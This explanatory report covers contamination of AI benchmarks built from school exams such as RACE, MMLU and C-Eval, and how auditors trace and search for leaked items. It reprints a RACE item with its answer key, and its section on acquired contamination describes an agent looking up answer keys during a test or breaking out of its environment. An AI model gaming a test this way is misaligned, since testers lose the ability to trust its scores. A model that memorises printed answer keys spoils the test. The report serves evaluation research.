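# Contamination of AI benchmarks built from school examinations

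## Exam-based benchmarks and what counts as contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers publish the percentage of questions a language model answers correctly, and readers take it as a sign of what the model can do. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of questions that teachers or examination boards first wrote for school and university students. Those questions also circulate on homework and revision sites, often with the answers, and developers train language models on text from the web. A model's training data may therefore include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It makes a high score hard to interpret, because a model gets the same mark whether it works out an answer or recalls it from training.

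Exams are a convenient source of benchmark questions. Teachers have already done the slow and expensive work of writing questions that separate students who understand the material from those who do not. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, so marking needs no judgement and laboratories can compare results. People take the same kind of test, so a model's score can be compared with human scores, though that comparison is often weaker than it looks.

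### The RACE reading test

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) presents an English reading comprehension test of the same name. Its questions come from the English exams of Chinese middle-school and high-school students aged 12 to 18, which the team took from free public websites. The team saw three faults in the large reading datasets then in use. The answer options came directly from the passage, so a program could often find the right one by matching words. Crowd workers or automatic procedures had produced most of the questions, with a good deal of error. The way the data had been collected also often skewed the range of topics. The team expected exams written by English teachers to avoid all three faults. When crowd workers classified a sample of 500 RACE questions, they put 59.2% in the categories that need reasoning from one or more sentences and only 15.8% under plain word matching.

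The dataset holds 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Lai and colleagues set aside 4,934 questions for testing and released 87,866 for training; the rest are for tuning.

In their sample passage, a girl called Alice in an English village hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she cannot pay the postage. Sir Rowland Hill pays it for her. Alice then admits that the letter is empty, because her fiancé had agreed to put signs on the envelope to tell her that he was well and had found work. Hill later devises a cheap stamp for the sender to buy, and the Penny Black appears in 1840. Five questions follow. The second asks why Alice gave the letter back, and the correct option is D, that she already knew its contents. Option B, that she had no money, is a good distractor (wrong option) because it repeats Alice's own excuse, which only the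 second half of the story shows to be false. The answer key, which records the correct options, is ADABC for the five questions. An item is everything needed to ask and mark one question. Here, that means the passage, the question, its options and one letter of the key.

The models of 2017 did badly. Guessing gives 24.9%, a simple word-matching rule reached 32.2%, and the two best neural networks reached 43.3% and 44.1%. Lai and colleagues set the human ceiling at 94.5%, which is the share of questions they judged, on inspection, to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. The people who took the test were crowd workers, who scored 73.3% on the sample of 500, and Lai and colleagues doubted that all of them had read carefully. The comparison did not include the students for whom teachers wrote the exams.

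### Other exam benchmarks and current scores

Other researchers have built tests from exams in the same way, for other subjects and in other languages.

| Benchmark | Exam source | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18 | Reading comprehension | Passage with four-option questions |
| ARC | US grade-school science tests | Science | Multiple choice, mostly four options |
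| MMLU | Practice questions for US graduate admission, medical licensing and other exams; university course questions | 57 subjects | Four-option questions |
| C-Eval | Chinese school, university and professional exams | 52 subjects, in Chinese | Four-option questions |
| AGIEval | Admission and qualification exams, among them the gaokao, the SAT and the US law school test | Reading, mathematics, law and others | Mostly multiple choice |
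| Gaokao sets | China's national university entrance exam | School subjects | Multiple choice and written answers |

MMLU differs from RACE in aim as well as range. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed it to measure what a model has learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The collection has 15,908 questions, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, answered 43.9% of the test items correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

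Models have since closed most of the gap on both tests. In June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA compared five open base models in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Such models have public weights and have been pretrained, but not yet trained to act as assistants. They scored between 91.96% and 93.30% on RACE, between 95.22% and 97.35% on ARC's harder part, and between 86.50% and 89.08% on MMLU. Their scores were lower on the English part of AGIEval, at 69.30% to 78.73%. On C-Eval, three base models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 92.1% to 93.1%, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Small differences between reports mean little, because the way questions are presented also changes. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, NVIDIA began showing the model all the options of an ARC question at once.

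RACE is still used, but less widely than before. NVIDIA reported it again in October 2026, when the larger of the two base models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) scored 91.39%. DeepSeek's September table for base models still includes C-Eval and AGIEval but omits RACE, ARC and the original MMLU. Developers now test finished models on harder material. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, compares them on educational knowledge using MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers who study testing also still use RACE as source material, and *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) uses its high-school part this way.

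Five models score within 1.34 percentage points of each other on RACE, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which of them reads best. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the highest observed score and are statistically indistinguishable. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the models are indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. NVIDIA's five RACE scores, with 4,934 test questions, give about 0.91. That result depends heavily on how the questions are counted. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only the square root of n. If all 4,934 are counted, the gap is two and a half standard errors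 and the index is almost zero. A safer observation is that the best of the five models scores 1.2 points below the estimated ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues do not treat saturation as bad in itself, since models may all score near the top because they have mastered the task. They may also score that high because they have all seen the test.

### From exam page to training data

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) note in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* that Common Crawl, the best-known public collection, grows by about 20 terabytes a month and supplied more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA models. Developers strip such pages down to text, discard what looks worthless, remove duplicates and add books, code and other sources to form the training corpus.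 DeepSeek describes a typical process for web pages with pictures. It applies rule-based and statistical filters, removes duplicates, then uses models to grade each document for quality. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus, and the training process adjusts its internal weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more likely.

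This procedure does not identify pages of exam questions. A quality filter arguably favours a homework site that prints the Penny Black story, the five questions and the answer letters ADABC, because the page is clean prose on an educational subject. Removing duplicates normally leaves one copy, so somebody has to search for the item specifically to keep it out.

Exam material can enter a model at several stages of training, starting with pretraining. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA mixed mathematics and code examples in the style of fine-tuning data (tasks with worked answers) into the last phase of pretraining. For its October models it added distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each next token. The smaller model could in principle learn parts of an answer key that the larger one had memorised. NVIDIA also had a model translate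 English documents, including educational pages and question-answer material, into 22 Indian languages. If those documents included an exam page, a search for its English wording would miss the Hindi or Tamil version. After pretraining, models are fine-tuned on sample conversations and tasks, then trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a checker rewards correct solutions. Some of NVIDIA's reinforcement learning problems come from past programming competitions.

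None of this shows that a test item entered NVIDIA's models after pretraining, but a full check would have to cover all of these places. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered the pretraining data but not fine-tuning.

### Contamination depends on the ability measured

Li and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two forms of contamination. In input-only contamination, the training data included the passage or the question but not the answer. A site produces this form if it prints the Penny Black story and questions but keeps the answer key in a teachers' file. In input-and-label contamination, the training data included the question with its correct answer, which is called a "label" in machine learning. A site produces this form if it prints the key, ADABC, at the foot of the page. Li and colleagues regard the second form as generally more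 serious because a model can memorise the question and answer together, but they do not dismiss the first, because a model may gain something from having learned the input alone.

These definitions describe what was in the data. Whether the score is still valid depends on what it is supposed to measure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, begin with two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. They argue that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability it is claimed to have.

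The fourth Penny Black question asks who thought of using stamps, and the answer is B, Sir Rowland Hill. A model that learned this from an encyclopedia has prepared properly for a history test, but in a reading test it can use that knowledge to answer without the passage. A model that has only memorised B as the fourth letter of the key has shown neither knowledge of history nor reading ability. The second question, about Alice's motive, is much harder to answer from general knowledge, because a reader has to follow the story to see through her excuse.

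Whether a training document counts as contamination therefore depends on the test and on the claim based on its score. A biography of Hill in the corpus does no harm to a history benchmark but may compromise a few items in RACE. MMLU is a harder case because Hendrycks and colleagues built it to test both world knowledge and problem solving. A textbook chapter on anatomy is fair preparation for its medical questions, but a worked solution to one of its mathematics questions, with the same numbers, lets a model answer without solving the problem.

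Practice questions fall somewhere in between. Medical students learn facts from them, and a model may do so too. A model that has read a question about a damaged artery along with its answer may have learned some anatomy that it can apply to another patient, or it may reproduce the same option whenever it sees that wording. Only the first looks like ordinary learning. Both give the right answer to the original question, so telling them apart would require a changed version of it.

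### Five routes to a contaminated score

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by how the information reaches the model. In four of their five types, it arrives during training, and the types differ in what the information concerns: the test item, the material behind the item, an event that later settled the answer, or similar items in general. In the fifth, the model obtains the answer while taking the test. They chose this division because each type persists despite a remedy that works against the previous one. Keeping a test set private, the usual precaution, prevents only the first type.

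The first type, which Angulo and colleagues call direct, covers the item in any form, whether copied, partly paraphrased, translated or laid out differently. The page with the Penny Black questions and their answer key, ADABC, belongs here, and so would its Hindi translation. They place leaks through fine-tuning or distillation under this type or the next, depending on what leaked. They draw the boundary by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. That rule fits exam-based tests poorly. RACE's questions were on Chinese websites before RACE existed, so keeping RACE private would not have prevented the exposure. It makes more sense to class the case by what reaches the corpus, which is still the item with its key.

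Derivative contamination occurs when a model has been trained on the source material for a benchmark's questions, even if it has never seen the questions themselves. Examiners often adapt reading passages from stories or news reports, and a model may have read the original or another account of the same events. This counts as contamination in a reading test, since the model can answer from its training data rather than from the passage. The category fits knowledge tests poorly, because studying the textbook behind a biology question is how students are meant to prepare. Angulo and colleagues have other cases in mind, such as a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports, where a model is meant to weigh the evidence but can recall the report's conclusion instead.

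School exams offer almost no examples of temporal contamination, which occurs when a question asks for a prediction but the model's training data extends past the date the outcome became known, so the model can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. An example would be a geography exam that gives ten years of census figures and asks whether a town will grow, given to a model whose training data includes the next census. The category does not apply to RACE, because its questions are about the passage and later events don't change the answers.

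In distributional contamination, the test items may be entirely new, but the model has seen so many with the same pattern that it can bypass the intended reasoning. RACE is exposed to this by design because its 87,866 released training questions come from the same kind of exam as its test questions, and the same tasks recur, such as identifying the best title, the main idea or the author's attitude. A model can learn how examiners phrase correct summaries and write distractors. There is some evidence that such practice carries over to other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on earlier question-answering datasets that included RACE, and it scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points above a GPT-3 with about sixteen times as many parameters. The comparison cannot show how much of that gain came from better question answering and how much from familiarity with the format.

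For this type, it is hardest to say what counts as contamination, because students also drill past papers and schools do not call that cheating. Angulo and colleagues propose a procedure rather than a threshold. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that leave the required ability the same, such as new names, altered numbers or an added irrelevant clause, and then reports the score on both versions. For example, Alice could become Mary, and the messages on the envelope's signs could change. A drop larger than chance would be evidence that the model relied on the pattern, though Angulo and colleagues do not call it proof.

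The last type, acquired contamination, occurs during a particular run of the test. An agent with web search could search for the first line of the Penny Black story and find a page with the answer key. It might also find the answer in a file that the testers left within reach, or break out of the environment meant to contain it. This type does not apply to a base model that has no tools and can only choose among four options, because the model has no way to look up answers during the run. Other cases are less clear. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders code published evaluations for what they disclosed, and the two often disagreed on this type. Ten of the eighteen disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the type applied to the evaluation at all.

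## Tracing where questions and answer keys have spread

Whether a model could have been trained on an item depends on where the item has appeared. Before searching any training corpus, an auditor can create a provenance record for each item. The record needs five entries: the item's source exam, the sites that host it, the earliest date it was public, whether the answer key is on the same page, and any known copies.

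The date matters because a model cannot have learned an item from the web if its training data ends before the item appeared there. The position of the key distinguishes input-only contamination from the more serious kind, in which the answers appear with the questions. The auditor can use the hosts and known copies to decide what to search for and in which languages. Compiling full records for a benchmark of several thousand items would take a long time, but a random sample of a few hundred is probably enough to show how the items have spread.

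### RACE was public before it was a benchmark

Lai and colleagues collected 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions for RACE from three large, free public websites in China, and kept about a fifth of them. They dropped questions that did not have exactly four options and anything that relied on images or tables. They also dropped questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", because plain text loses the underlining and the paragraph breaks. They removed duplicate passages too, which means some passages were already online more than once by 2017.

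One of the three sites, xkw.com, showed its answers as images. Lai and colleagues read them with two optical character recognition programs, which turn pictures of text into text, and threw out every answer on which the two disagreed. This was easy because the programs only had to recognise a printed A, B, C or D. But a crawler that keeps only text would have saved the questions from such a page without the key. RACE's free download removed that obstacle by putting the passage, questions, options and correct letters together as text.

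For the Penny Black item, the record looks like this:

| Entry | What is known |
|---|---|
| Original exam | An English exam for Chinese students aged 12 to 18; school and year unknown |
| Host sites | At least one of three Chinese sites; Lai and colleagues name only xkw.com |
| Public since | 2017 at the latest |
| Key on the same page | As an image if the item came from xkw.com; unknown for the other two sites |
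| Known copies | The RACE download, and the paper that introduced RACE |

The second copy, which is easy to overlook, is in Lai and colleagues' paper. They print the whole passage with all five questions and the answer key, ADABC, underneath. Papers that introduce benchmarks usually include a few sample items, and developers have good reason to train models on research papers.

The questions were already public, so keeping RACE private could have protected only Lai and colleagues' selection of items and their text version of the answer keys from xkw.com. The roughly 422,000 questions they left out were also public. Chinese web pages used to train a model may therefore contain far more of these exams than the RACE training set does.

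### MMLU and C-Eval tried to avoid exposed questions

Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for exams and questions meant for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues considered the risk that models had already seen the exact questions, and noted that most came from PDFs or from websites with questions and answers on separate pages. A model trained on one of those question pages would not see the correct answer next to the question. This argument is weaker for a PDF with the answers at the back, because converting the file captures both questions and answers, though many pages apart. Hendrycks and colleagues also promised a list of their sources so that developers could exclude those pages from future training data.

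Questions and answer keys that were first published separately may since have been put together on the same page. Li and colleagues searched crawled pages for MMLU's test questions and found 4,077, of which 3,399 (83%) had the answer on the same page. The share is probably lower for copies in general, because the search queries included the correct answer and so favoured pages that contained it. Some of the questions may also come from the minority of sources that never separated the two. Even so, whether the original source separated questions from answers is poor evidence of whether its copies do.

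C-Eval's team planned for contamination before collecting any questions. In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) reasoned that questions from China's national exams are widely available online, so they used mock exams and small local exams, such as those of particular high schools. AGIEval, by contrast, uses the official questions. Most of C-Eval's material came as PDF or Word documents, and the team expected crawlers to have missed much of it. They parsed the documents into a common format, rewriting formulas by hand where necessary. Some college questions came from past papers of leading Chinese universities, which students had posted publicly. About 2,000 more were used with permission from the Weipu website, which does not offer them free to the public.

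When a question collected for C-Eval had more than four options, Huang and colleagues deleted wrong ones at random. The C-Eval version can therefore lack one or two of the original's wrong options, and an auditor who searches for the complete item may miss the source page.

The precautions seem to have had little effect. Li and colleagues checked the 1,346 questions in C-Eval's validation split, the part meant for tuning, and found 616 of them on crawled pages, the highest share among the six benchmarks they examined. They note that people usually assume exam documents in PDF or Word format are safer because crawlers often do not index them.

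Some of the matching pages may be copies of C-Eval rather than of the mock exams, because C-Eval came out in May 2023 with the answers to its validation questions and the search covered pages up to October 2023. The count does not distinguish between the two. If most of the pages are older than the benchmark, choosing obscure exams failed as a precaution, but if most are newer, the release caused the exposure. The provenance record therefore needs a date for each copy as well as for the original.

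### How copies multiply

Students post questions they cannot answer, other people reply, and tutoring and flashcard sites reprint the questions and replies. *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend with Large-Scale Multi-Subject Question-Answering Data* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows some of this copying. The researchers collected 638,436 Chinese exam questions, which they call ExamQA, and entered each one into a web search engine. They kept the short extracts on the first page of results, usually about ten per question, and print a few in the paper.

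One of Yu and colleagues' examples is an economics question about what Milton Friedman thought transmits monetary policy. The search returned a July 2014 post in which a user asks for the correct answer and an explanation. The question had therefore been online for years before they collected it, but the extract they print does not contain the answer.

Another example is a programming question that asks for the value of an expression. The correct option is B, 6.000000, because the result is a decimal number, and the integer 6 is a distractor. In one extract, a help site gives 6 as the "best answer". Another extract gives reasons for ruling out option B, so that page probably lists the options in a different order.

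Some copies of a question can lead a model to the wrong answer. If a help site gives a distractor as the answer, a model that learns from it may pick that distractor. A model that has memorised a letter from a copy with reordered options may also pick the wrong option with some confidence. An auditor who finds a copy should therefore record which answer it gives, if any. Li and colleagues show an MMLU question on a page that has neither the options nor the answer.

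Many question-and-answer pages also carry labels that make them easy to extract automatically. Site owners use a shared set of tags called Schema.org to tell search engines which text is a question and which is an answer. *CCQA* (2021) describes a dataset built from these tags, with about 130 million question-answer pairs from 13 releases of Common Crawl between May 2020 and May 2021. Of these pairs, 55 million are unique. Some repeats come from the same page saved again after an update, and others from separate pages with the same question. The pairs cover questions of every kind, so the figures do not measure exam material, but they show how easily a developer can extract questions already joined to their answers, even if the original exam kept them separate.

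Publishing a benchmark creates more copies of its questions. Li and colleagues traced some exposed items from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to huggingface.co, a site where researchers share datasets. Researchers also turn one dataset into another. Yu and colleagues machine-translated RACE and a second English dataset from language exams, then trained Chinese models on the result. If the translated items included the Penny Black story, its record needs another entry for the Chinese copy.

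### Exam questions collected as training data

Developers created some of the largest collections of exam questions to use as training data. Yu and colleagues built ExamQA to test whether training on school and university subjects improves reading comprehension. Their method raised accuracy on C3, a Chinese reading test made from language exams, from 73.4% to 78.5%. A gain of that size gives developers a good reason to look for more exam questions.

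ExamQA draws on freely accessible exams, including mock exams, and covers at least 48 of the 62 top-level subjects in China's official classification. Yu and colleagues removed duplicates and left out questions that depend on a reading passage, which should exclude most items of the kind C3 contains. They also discarded any search extract containing two or more of the answer options, since it had probably reproduced the exam question. This was meant to give the model useful background text rather than to protect a test. In describing how they built the collection, they mention no comparison with test sets.

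ExamQA's makers could not have compared it with C-Eval, which appeared two years later. Both draw on free Chinese mock exams in many of the same subjects, so some overlap is likely. A developer who trains on ExamQA now would have to make that comparison and repeat it for each new benchmark built from the same exams. The same is true of any old training set, because its makers could have filtered out only the tests they knew about.

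Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, searched Common Crawl for pages of this kind. They trained a small classifier to distinguish 100,000 exam problems, taken from several educational websites, from 100,000 random web documents. They kept the roughly 600,000 websites where the classifier found more than 1,000 matching documents, then used GPT-3.5 to select about 50,000 sites likely to contain questions with answers. After a second round with a better classifier and a check of the sites by GPT-4, they had 18 million documents.

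A language model then extracted question-answer pairs from the cleaned pages, and found them in only 30% of the documents. Two models reformatted the pairs and wrote out the reasoning where a page gave only an answer. The final set has 10 million pairs, 86.73% from exam-style questions and the rest from forums. A benchmark's makers would want nearly the opposite, since the procedure selects exam pages, keeps the answers and adds missing explanations.

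To check for overlap, Yue and colleagues removed every web page that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer in any benchmark they planned to use. Those benchmarks included ARC and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, but not RACE or C-Eval. They then trained Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered collection. Its score rose from 74.2% to 81.7% on ARC's harder part and from 50.1% to 62.4% on the MMLU subjects.

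They interpret these gains as general improvement in reasoning. The filter makes simple recall of the test a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because a ten-word match would miss a reworded or translated copy of an item. Practice with the exam format may also explain part of the gain.

The rewriting creates a separate problem for later auditors. In one of the team's examples, the web page asks for the two main ways that minerals are classified, and the rewritten version asks for "the primary criteria used for classifying minerals in mineralogy". The two questions share no long run of words. Yue and colleagues filtered the web pages, so their check used the original wording. Someone who checks the finished collection against RACE can search only the rewritten wording, and may find no match even where the web page contained a RACE question.

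### Growth between 2017 and 2023

Exam questions continue to spread after a benchmark's makers have collected them. Li and colleagues compared web pages from 2017–2020 with pages from 2020–2023 and found that the share of exposed items rose by up to 21 percentage points for ARC, MMLU and C-Eval, the benchmarks built from academic tests. For MMLU, the share rose from between 8.7% and 9.7%, depending on the version of their paper, to 29.1%. It rose by only 0.2 points for Winogrande, whose questions were written from scratch, and 0.3 points for CommonsenseQA, which is based on a little-known database of everyday facts.

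Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the way people share and discuss exam questions. Another explanation is that the benchmarks themselves spread. MMLU came out in September 2020, just before the later period began, so that period includes copies of the dataset as well as the exams. But researchers copy public datasets such as Winogrande and CommonsenseQA in the same way, and their exposure hardly changed. This suggests that dataset copies alone do not usually produce a rise of 20 points, though they may explain part of MMLU's rise because it is much more widely used than either.

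The method may also exaggerate the growth, because a search engine in 2023 could return only pages that still existed, and some from 2017–2020 must have disappeared by then. However, Meta searched the actual training data of its Llama 2 models and marked about 11% of MMLU as seriously contaminated. That is only slightly above the figure Li and colleagues obtained for the earlier period, so missing pages probably account for little of the rise.

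For HellaSwag, they report an increase of 8.3 points, but the rates they give for the two periods, 8.3% and 12.4%, are only 4.1 points apart. Their reported rise of roughly 20 points for MMLU matches the rates for the two periods, so it is safer to rely on.

### Blocklists and paywalls

If exposed items come from a few websites, developers could tell their crawlers to skip those sites. Li and colleagues found that exposed HellaSwag items were heavily concentrated on certain websites, and they suggest that blocking a small number of these would remove much of the problem.

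Li and colleagues then tested the list of links to block that came with MMLU's first release. Of the 4,077 exposed questions they had found, blocking those links would have caught 1.5% (about 60), and blocking every page on the listed domains would have caught 21% (about 860). They explain that listed links soon stop working while the content moves elsewhere, and they recommend updating such lists regularly.

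The two benchmarks also differ in origin, since HellaSwag takes text from WikiHow, a single popular site of how-to articles, while students gathered MMLU's questions from many places. The MMLU list shows where they found the questions in 2020, not where copies were three years later. A list based on current matches should work better, at least for a time. It would still have to cover a great many sites, given that Yue and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to identify roughly 50,000 promising ones. A developer who blocks whole domains also loses everything else on them, including the lessons and explanations that make educational sites worth crawling.

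Auditors will find a list of sites to search most useful. Li and colleagues chart the domains where they found ARC and MMLU items, and Yue and colleagues chart the leading websites in their collection. Both charts are reasonable starting points for an English-language exam, and xkw.com is an obvious one for Chinese exams.

The evidence on paywalls is indirect. If a site shows everyone the question but only subscribers the answer, a crawl should collect only the question. Telling crawlers to stay away should keep both the question and the answer out of the crawl, if the crawlers comply. Neither measure affects copies that users post elsewhere. C-Eval shows that this happens, since some of its university questions came from past papers that students had shared.

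Paywalled questions can also become public through a benchmark, as the Weipu questions did. Huang and colleagues, who had permission to include them, divided the benchmark's items at random and released the answers for about 11.5% of the whole collection, keeping the rest private. If the Weipu questions were divided like the others, about 230 of the 2,000 were released with their answers. An auditor who knew which items came from Weipu could test the paywall's effect more directly by searching for copies older than May 2023 and comparing the proportion found with that for the free mock exams. A much lower proportion for the Weipu items would suggest that the paywall had kept them out of crawls until the benchmark appeared.

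## Searching the web and training corpora for test items

Once a provenance record has shown where copies of an item could have come from, the next step is to look for those copies. An auditor can search the training corpus if the developer has published it. Otherwise, the auditor has to search the web and treat a page that contains the item as a sign that the corpus may contain it too.

### Matching items against an open corpus

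The usual check looks for runs of words that a test item and a training document have in common.

1. **Normalise the text**, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. The makers of an open training dataset, *MixtureVitae* (2025), put all characters into one standard form, changed capitals to lower case, split the text into words and dropped common words such as "the" and "of".
2. **Choose n** and list every run of n consecutive words in the item. A text of L words has L − n + 1 of these n-grams. Thirteen is a common choice. Chinese has no spaces between words, so *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes a mixed Chinese and English corpus, counts each Chinese character as half a word. A 13-gram is then 26 characters long.
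3. **Count the matches.** The benchmark is far smaller than the corpus, so developers usually index the benchmark's n-grams and run the corpus past them once.
4. **Set a threshold** for how much overlap makes an item count as contaminated.

Exam papers need some cleaning before the third step, because an instruction to read the passage and choose the best answer from A, B, C and D may be longer than 13 words and appears on thousands of pages. *MixtureVitae* used pattern rules to remove such instructions and other stock phrases. It also removed any n-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, which left only text unique to the test.

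### Four thresholds applied to one item

Li and colleagues summarise four rules that developers have used. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged an item if it shared any 13-gram with the training data, and used shorter runs, down to eight words, for some tests. For GPT-4, it looked for a shared string of at least 50 characters. For PaLM, Google flagged an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the data. For Llama 2, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that fell inside matching text, allowing small mismatches, and called the item seriously contaminated if that share exceeded 80%. Li and colleagues could not establish exactly how Meta's matching worked.

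These rules can give different results for the same page. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a 25-word accounting question from MMLU, which asks what would happen if a company extended its customers' credit period from 30 days to 60. The words "days, in response to a similar action taken by all of our competitors" follow the figure 60. The question has thirteen 13-grams and eighteen 8-grams.

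Suppose the corpus contains two pages. One is a company's blog post, unrelated to any exam, saying the company now gives customers 90 "days in response to a similar action taken by all of our competitors". The other is a quiz page that reprints the question with its answer but changes 60 days to 45.

| Rule | Blog post | Altered quiz page |
|---|---|---|
| Any 13-gram (GPT-3) | Flagged: 1 of 13 | Flagged: 5 of 13 |
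| 50 characters in a row (GPT-4) | Flagged | Flagged |
| 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | Not flagged: 6 of 18 (33%) | Not flagged: 10 of 18 (56%) |
| 80% of tokens (Llama 2), counting words as tokens and allowing one mismatch | Not flagged: 13 of 25 (52%) | Flagged: 24 of 25 (96%) |

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 rules flag both the real copy and the blog post. The PaLM rule flags neither. It misses the copy because one changed word can break eight 8-grams, a large share of those in a short question. The Llama 2 rule gets both right here only because it allows for the changed number.

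Normalisation can also reverse the result. If the auditor drops common words first, the question shrinks to 13 or 14 words, so a 13-gram has to cover nearly all of it. The GPT-3 rule then flags neither page. When an audit reports "13-gram overlap", readers therefore also need to know how the auditor normalised the text.

The cut-off matters too. The 11% of MMLU that Meta found seriously contaminated rises to more than 16% if milder overlap counts.

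The better matching rule depends on the purpose of the search. A developer cleaning a corpus can flag too much, because little text is lost. *Beyond Rephrasing* removed 579 machine-written books, about 0.07% of the generated text, for sharing a single 13-gram with a test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the same rule removed 0.13% of 630 million rows. False flags do more harm when an auditor wants to compare scores on flagged and clean items, because each one puts an unexposed item in the wrong group. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also repeats its scan under the PaLM and Llama 2 rules, which is a sensible precaution for any audit.

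*Beyond Rephrasing* describes its counts as upper bounds because even a partial overlap triggers a flag. They are upper bounds only for word-for-word copies. The total number of leaked items could be higher because the check cannot find reworded ones.

### Giving rare phrases more weight

Newer tools are designed to avoid false flags by giving unusual phrases more weight than common ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such tool, decon, from the Allen Institute for AI. It gives each n-gram a weight that falls as more documents contain it, then adds up the weights of the matching n-grams. In the accounting question, the credit period would count for much more than "would likely result in". The tool scores the question first, and scores the answer and any passage only if the question matches well enough.

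*K2-Horizon* (2026) adapted this tool for its own training data. It lengthened the n-grams for questions from five tokens to eight and required short items to match more closely than long ones. It then reviewed the results for each benchmark and removed the documents that matched the 18 benchmarks it reports. A corpus described as cleaned may therefore still contain items from a test that was not on the developer's list.

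Rarity is a less reliable sign of contamination with exam questions, because popular ones appear in many places. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a filter that removes a document only if its matching n-grams occur fewer than ten times in the corpus. This keeps pages that merely contain a stock phrase, but it would also keep an exam question that ten revision sites have copied.

### Searching 46 terabytes with Infini-gram mini

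Scanning a whole corpus again for each new benchmark is slow. Xu and colleagues built Infini-gram mini, a search system that covers 46 terabytes of web text and finds exact strings without reading through it all. It uses an FM-index, a data structure common in genetics. To index the word "banana", for example, the first step is to list all its endings in alphabetical order and write next to each the letter that comes before it.

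| Row | Ending | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (end of text) | a |
| 2 | a | n |
| 3 | ana | n |
| 4 | anana | b |
| 5 | banana | (start of text) |
| 6 | na | a |
| 7 | nana | a |

To count "ana", the program works backwards from its last letter. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a". Two of them have an "n" in front, so "na" occurs twice, at the start of rows 6 and 7. Both of those rows have an "a" in front, so "ana" also occurs twice. Each step only counts letters in the right-hand column, and the number of steps depends on the length of the search string rather than the size of the corpus.

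The program can rebuild the text from the right-hand column, so it does not store the original. It keeps that column in compressed form, along with the text position of one row in 32, and works out the other positions as needed. The finished index is 44% of the size of the corpus. Counting how often a ten-character string occurs takes less than half a second, and counting a 1,000-character string takes up to about 25 seconds.

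To check an item, Xu and colleagues cut its question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculate

η = pieces found in the corpus ÷ all pieces.

They call the item dirty if η is at least 80%, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and clean below 20%. The pieces can come from different documents but must match exactly, including capitals, so small differences in formatting can hide a copy.

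Xu and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to check the text around each match. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web pages, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their answer in the same form as in the benchmark. Another 10.9% appeared without an answer. About 1% were false matches, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated list of sentences. They gave the model only 850 characters of each page, so it would have missed an answer key at the end of a long exam paper.

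### Searching the web when the corpus is closed

Li and colleagues designed their search for models whose training data nobody outside the company can read.

1. They turned each item into a search query by writing the correct answer into the blank, or after the question if there was no blank. They left out the distractors.
2. They sent the query to Bing and restricted the results to the years in which the developer had probably collected its data.
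3. They compared each page with the query using METEOR, a similarity score designed for machine translation. They used its recall score, roughly the share of the query's words that also appear in the page, and flagged the item above 0.75.
4. They checked whether Common Crawl had saved the page by looking up its address, which meant searching 2.5 terabytes of addresses instead of the pages themselves.

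Li and colleagues matched text with METEOR, which accepts different forms of a word and small insertions, because exact matching had missed too many real copies. To stop scattered words from adding up to a match, they penalised words out of order and compared the query only with stretches of text up to twice its length. The searches cost about $900 in total.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the similarity score with a judge, a language model that reads the search results and decides whether they contain the item. The tool sends the question and correct answer to Google and passes the results to GPT-5, which chooses one of four labels: the page has the question with its answer, the question alone, only information from which a reader could work out the answer, or nothing useful. A page that only teaches the relevant fact is not supposed to count. One sentence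 in the appendix reverses which labels count, presumably by mistake, so anyone who reuses the tool should check its code first.

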